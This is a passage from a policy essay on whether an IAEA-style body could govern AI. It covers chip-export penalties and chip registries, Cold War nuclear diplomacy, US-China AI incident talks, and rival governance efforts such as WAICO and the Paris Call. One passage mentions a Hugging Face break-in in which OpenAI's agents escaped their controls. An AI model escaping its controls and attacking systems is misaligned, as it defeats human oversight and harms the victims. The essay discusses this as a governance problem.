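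The developers are also private companies, whereas the IAEA makes findings against states. If a company hid a training run, the AI body would presumably ask the company's government to stop it, and would find the government in breach only if it refused. National regulators have much stronger powers than the IAEA. Belfield suggests they could halt an unauthorised run, penalise the developer and the data centre, and stop the company from assembling another large cluster of chips.

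Such powers would work well against a company that had deceived its own government, but badly if the government had ordered the secret project or was benefiting from it. The body would also find it hard to tell these situations apart, since officials could claim ignorance in either case.

Many countries would therefore object that the body would enforce its rules against weak states but not powerful ones. The NPT has long drawn the same complaint. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built its own nuclear weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls this imbalance structural domination, because the states that must accept inspections have little influence over enforcement.

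Unequal rules can still be useful. The world is probably safer with nine nuclear-armed states than it would be with 25, even though the arrangement is unfair to the others. This argument is weaker for AI, because dangerous new capabilities usually appear first in the leaders' models and reach others some months later. A body that could restrain only the followers could not stop the leaders from developing those capabilities.

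The objection is weaker against a body that only writes voluntary standards and collects incident reports, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed in September 2026.

### Access to chips as a penalty

Belfield proposes a penalty that would not depend on the Security Council. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. He takes the idea from the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

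He would introduce it in four steps:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry tracks it from factory to disposal. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for the chips in its possession, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips include security features. One possibility is a processor that slows or stops the chip unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate.
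4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part or do not comply, and resume sales if those countries change course.

The agreement would need few members, because the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect few buyers. Belfield estimates that the chips concerned are less than 1% of all high-end chips. The penalty would grow as the country's existing chips became outdated.

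Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. Countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the hierarchy, and China might see the agreement as hostile. He replies that American export controls, which began in October 2022, already have these effects and give China no way to get them lifted. His agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by proving that it complied.

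That reply also shows where the threat is weak. The United States already denies China the best chips, so the suppliers could not threaten to take them away. They would have to offer the chips as a reward and then be prepared to stop sales again. The threat would not work against the United States unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to cut off the country they rely on for military protection.

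A country can also rent chips it cannot import. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

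Moonshot, the developer of the leading open-weight model, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Cutting off access would be a slower and less certain penalty than switching off a data centre, but far more than the IAEA can impose.

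The rule also took effect without a vote by other countries, and none could veto it. This also makes it a poor substitute for an agreed penalty. A penalty encourages compliance only if the target expects to escape it by complying. The licence requirement applies to Chinese companies whether or not they follow any international safety standard, so Moonshot could not regain access by passing an inspection.

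A single government can also change its export controls for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. China had not agreed to any new oversight of its AI developers in exchange. If Washington can relax or tighten the controls in a trade negotiation, Beijing has little reason to treat them as a penalty for breaking a rule.

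Under an agreed penalty, members would decide in advance what counts as a breach, who judges the evidence and how a country regains access. They could borrow the snapback idea and end chip exports to a country found in breach unless most members voted to continue them. Belfield's certificates could go further if each one needed signatures from several governments, because no single supplier could then keep an ally's chips running. But the United States and China would each have to fill their most important data centres with chips that other countries could switch off, and trust those countries to do so only after a genuine breach.

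## Could the United States and China agree on such a body?

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but not to found an organisation. Trump rejects global regulation of AI, and China has set up its own AI organisation, which has no Western members. The IAEA's history is mildly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union helped found it during the Cold War. However, their first attempt at nuclear control failed, and general inspections came much later.

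### The plan that failed

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on controlling atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. In June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

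The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control later. At the end of the year the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

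The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 is more like Baruch's than like the IAEA, since OpenAI's and Baruch's would both have had direct power over the people doing dangerous work. A strict AI agreement could also stall over who acts first. China would probably want access to advanced chips before it opened its data centres to inspection, and the United States would want to inspect them before allowing that access.

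### Eisenhower's smaller offer

President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in a speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He suggested that governments donate uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have to disarm or let inspectors into its weapons plants.

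The Soviet government was unenthusiastic at first. It wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that spreading reactors around the world would also spread the material for bombs. India proved him right in 1974, when it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The United States began drafting the IAEA's statute with seven friendly governments. The Soviet Union later joined the negotiations, along with Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. In October 1956 a conference of 81 countries adopted the statute unanimously. It took effect on 29 July 1957, less than four years after the process began, with the Soviet Union as a founding member.

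In its early years, the IAEA had little to inspect. Most countries with reactors bought them from a supplier such as the United States, which did its own inspections, so few needed the agency's material. India and other developing countries feared that inspections would keep them dependent on the nuclear powers, and the Soviet Union also opposed strong safeguards at the time. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

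The Soviet position changed in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Moscow worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons, and both superpowers worried about China, which tested a bomb in October 1964. In August 1967 American and Soviet negotiators presented identical drafts of the NPT but left the safeguards article blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The treaty took effect in March 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech and almost 24 years after Baruch's.

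### What the rivals shared

By 1967 each superpower had an arsenal that the other could not eliminate, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting one. The NPT suited them because its main burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons, which at least gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb either.

Washington and Beijing both have an interest in keeping AI that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from criminals and terrorists. But the United States also considers Chinese developers a source of the danger. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States therefore has much less reason to accept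 equal limits than to want China restrained.

The US lead in computing power may also make American officials less interested in an agreement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A government with five times its rival's computing power may hope to stay ahead, much as American officials in 1946 hoped to keep their atomic monopoly for years. The two countries' best models are much closer. China's leading open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. American officials would find an agreement more attractive if they came to think their lead would not last.

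The two countries' different strengths could also be the basis of a trade. The United States could accept a limit on the size of training runs, which would mainly restrain American companies because they have the most chips. In return, China could accept a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models, which would mainly restrain Chinese companies because they publish the best open-weight models. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade, and it would require the kind of checking that both have so far avoided discussing.

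### The American position

The Trump administration had rejected global governance of AI well before Lehane's briefing. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

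Trump likewise told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day he met Xi there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

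The administration is more willing to join international groups that it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. China does not belong to Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer. By then, 34 other countries had also joined the United States in a statement supporting AI-driven growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise anonymous comments from a July forum on AI policy, where some participants doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer because it had no public framework. These participants also said that many of its members mainly wanted assurance that they would keep access to American models.

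At home the administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, a week after his UN speech, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not only systems that surpass people. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

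The Accord could help in a later negotiation, because the auditors' findings are the sort of evidence a foreign government would want. But China has no part in the Accord and cannot rely on it. The companies made voluntary commitments to the US president and will hire the auditors themselves.

### Talks about warnings

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May and agreed to start talks between their governments. The talks, due to begin in September, would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Biden administration held one round in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed.

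On 20 September, Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of trade consultations.

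The trade talks were a useful place to discuss AI because the two teams already met often and could report directly to their presidents. But a dispute about tariffs could disrupt the AI talks too. The officials in charge were also economic policymakers, who would need help from engineers to decide what counts as a serious AI incident.

Beijing accepted within a week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The seventh item is a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. The two countries would hold the next exchange in November and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

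The American version is almost identical, except that it says "SI" wherever the Chinese one says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's list does not mention this agreement or use the term. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows that two governments can easily give different accounts of what they decided at the same meeting.

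CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The incident channel is more like a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union than like the IAEA. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might cause a nuclear detonation. The agreement needed no inspectors or organisation, because both governments wanted to avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding.

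The 1971 agreement and the nuclear accident convention that followed Chernobyl at least described the events they covered. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what either side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

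A narrow rule about threats to national security might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents did not attack China and the victim was a private company. A rule about any loss of control would cover it, because the agents had escaped their controls.

Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A warning that a model has escaped reveals the model's abilities and its developer's poor security. The government may not know about the incident, since the company finds out first. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's rules for reporting incidents, and the September texts do not mention any.

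### From warnings to testing

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a broader plan in which the dialogue would also let the two governments exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). This is close to the first step Lehane suggested in May, connecting CAISI with its foreign counterparts. Exchanging methods would not oblige either side to show the other a model or a test result. Bessent made no commitment to slow AI development, and he warned that the two countries' interests would "not always coincide".

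Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. That would be considerably wider in scope than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The exact scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out much of what armed forces do.

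Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It reports that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's mentions whether the AI exchange due in November had taken place.

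Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls remained major points of disagreement. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a promise that requires little of either side, but a limit on training would directly affect the competition.

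Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two presidents' fourth meeting of the year was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Frequent summits help a new channel get started, but one that depends on the two presidents getting along may not last after they leave office.

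### China's own organisation

China has usually preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, where every country has a seat and developing countries have a large majority. In 2023, Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for an international body within the UN framework. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies.

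Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but the organisation stands outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. China is evidently willing to build institutions outside the UN even though it supports the UN.

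China has tried to present the two as compatible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table, which is an awkward principle for a body led from either Shanghai or Washington.

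WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi described it as an answer to the needs of developing countries and promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. This is closer to the IAEA's technical cooperation than to its safeguards. China is offering other countries help using AI, much as Eisenhower offered them help using nuclear energy.

Participants at the July forum noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and said its launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. Some suggested that China had done more for developing countries by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. The criticism may be premature, since the organisation was only a week old and the IAEA also had little to do in its first years.

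There is no public record of Beijing replying directly to Lehane's proposal. More generally, Chinese officials want a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and they contrast their own plans for AI with an exclusive club. American leadership of a global body would be hard to reconcile with that position.

### Who would lead

The two halves of Lehane's suggestion appeal to different audiences. The Trump administration might accept an international body if the United States controlled it, because such a body could not easily restrain American companies. But that control is also China's main reason to stay out. Giving China equal power would make the body easier for Beijing to join but harder for Trump to accept. OpenAI's September plan avoided the problem by starting without China.

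China faced a similar choice over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It dismissed the treaty as an attempt by the two superpowers to protect their nuclear monopoly and stayed out for 22 years. It joined in 1992, when the treaty already recognised it as a nuclear power and it had little to give up.

The IAEA is US-led in a weaker sense that both sides might accept. An American president proposed the agency, American officials wrote the first draft of its Statute, and a former American congressman, Sterling Cole, was its first Director General. The United States is still its largest contributor, paying about a quarter of the regular budget. But the agency is based in neutral Vienna, the United States has one vote, and no American has been Director General since 1961. If OpenAI means that Washington should start the new body and pay for much of it, China could join without accepting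 a subordinate role.

The United States and China could also lead jointly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s as permanent co-chairs of the Geneva committee that negotiated the NPT. Each co-chair could consult its allies and then settle the hardest points with the other. In the new dialogue, Washington and Beijing could agree on an AI test or a definition of an AI incident, then invite other countries to adopt it. Other countries might resent rules that two powers had written for everyone, as India did with the NPT.

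The two countries could also keep separate organisations and connect them. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so a country can belong to both. Participants at the July forum feared that the two groups would further divide AI governance into rival camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. Shared technical definitions would reduce that risk even if the organisations never merged.

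### Disagreement about the danger

Critics of an IAEA for AI also object that governments do not agree on what they are trying to prevent. By 1946 governments knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city, but the worst predicted harms from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are.

Governments have shown different priorities. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The American representative spoke about adoption and economic growth. Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax" in September, ABC News reported.

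China's view is less clear. Some participants at the July forum thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously only after seeing evidence of AI that matched people across most tasks. Others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. But officials who use the same risk categories can at least compare their evidence, and participants noted that Chinese AI law includes the same broad categories as the international safety reports, namely misuse, malfunction and harm to society as a whole.

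The disagreement matters more for measures that require larger sacrifices. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without agreeing on who had caused the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, a government would lose little by joining an AI incident channel, even if it expected few serious incidents. Companies and their countries could lose a great deal under a cap on capability, which OpenAI proposed in November. Governments would accept a cap only if they believed the danger was large and fairly close.

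Supporters of an AI body can therefore reasonably reply that institutions may begin small. The July participants doubted that the UN would achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on particular problems, and they suggested two: how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident, and how to report risks that AI poses to the financial system. Both countries could suffer from these problems, and they could work on them without agreeing on superintelligence.

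The weakness of starting small is that it takes time. The UN panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The IAEA's statute took effect almost 44 months after Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech. If the trend continued for that long, agents could handle tasks about 75 to 2,000 times as large as at the start. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

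A crisis could speed up agreement. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the accident convention followed Chernobyl even sooner. A serious AI incident might have the same effect if both countries were victims. But if one country's model did the damage and the other suspected an attack, agreement could become harder. That is a good reason to settle the rules for the incident channel beforehand.

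### Paris, New York and Manchester

Other governments have not waited for Washington and Beijing. The table compares the main efforts by who takes part and what they can do.

| Effort | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Hold talks and pass on warnings |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 founding countries, including China but not the United States | Help members develop and use AI |
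| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Discuss, with a second session in May 2027 |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, without the United States or China | Promise outside testing and shared alerts |
| Guterres's framework, called for on 23 November | All countries, if they agree | Manage AI risks under independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact, proposed on 30 November | The G20, which includes both | Not yet settled |

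Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the US–China dialogue, it includes a promise by developers themselves to share alerts about serious incidents.

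Guterres called for countries to develop a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. He can bring governments together but cannot make them agree. The United States has already rejected global regulation, and it could veto any attempt to have the Security Council impose the framework.

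Britain's plan has the best chance of bringing the United States and China into one agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's central demand, that people must always keep control of AI, is nearly the same as what Xi asked of Trump in Shenzhen.

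Agreeing on that sentence would be easier than agreeing on independent checks, which would require each government to decide who may examine its companies. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either the United States or China could hold out for weaker wording. The other members have gone ahead without the United States before, adopting a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while it boycotted the summit. But a Manchester Compact without the United States would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based.
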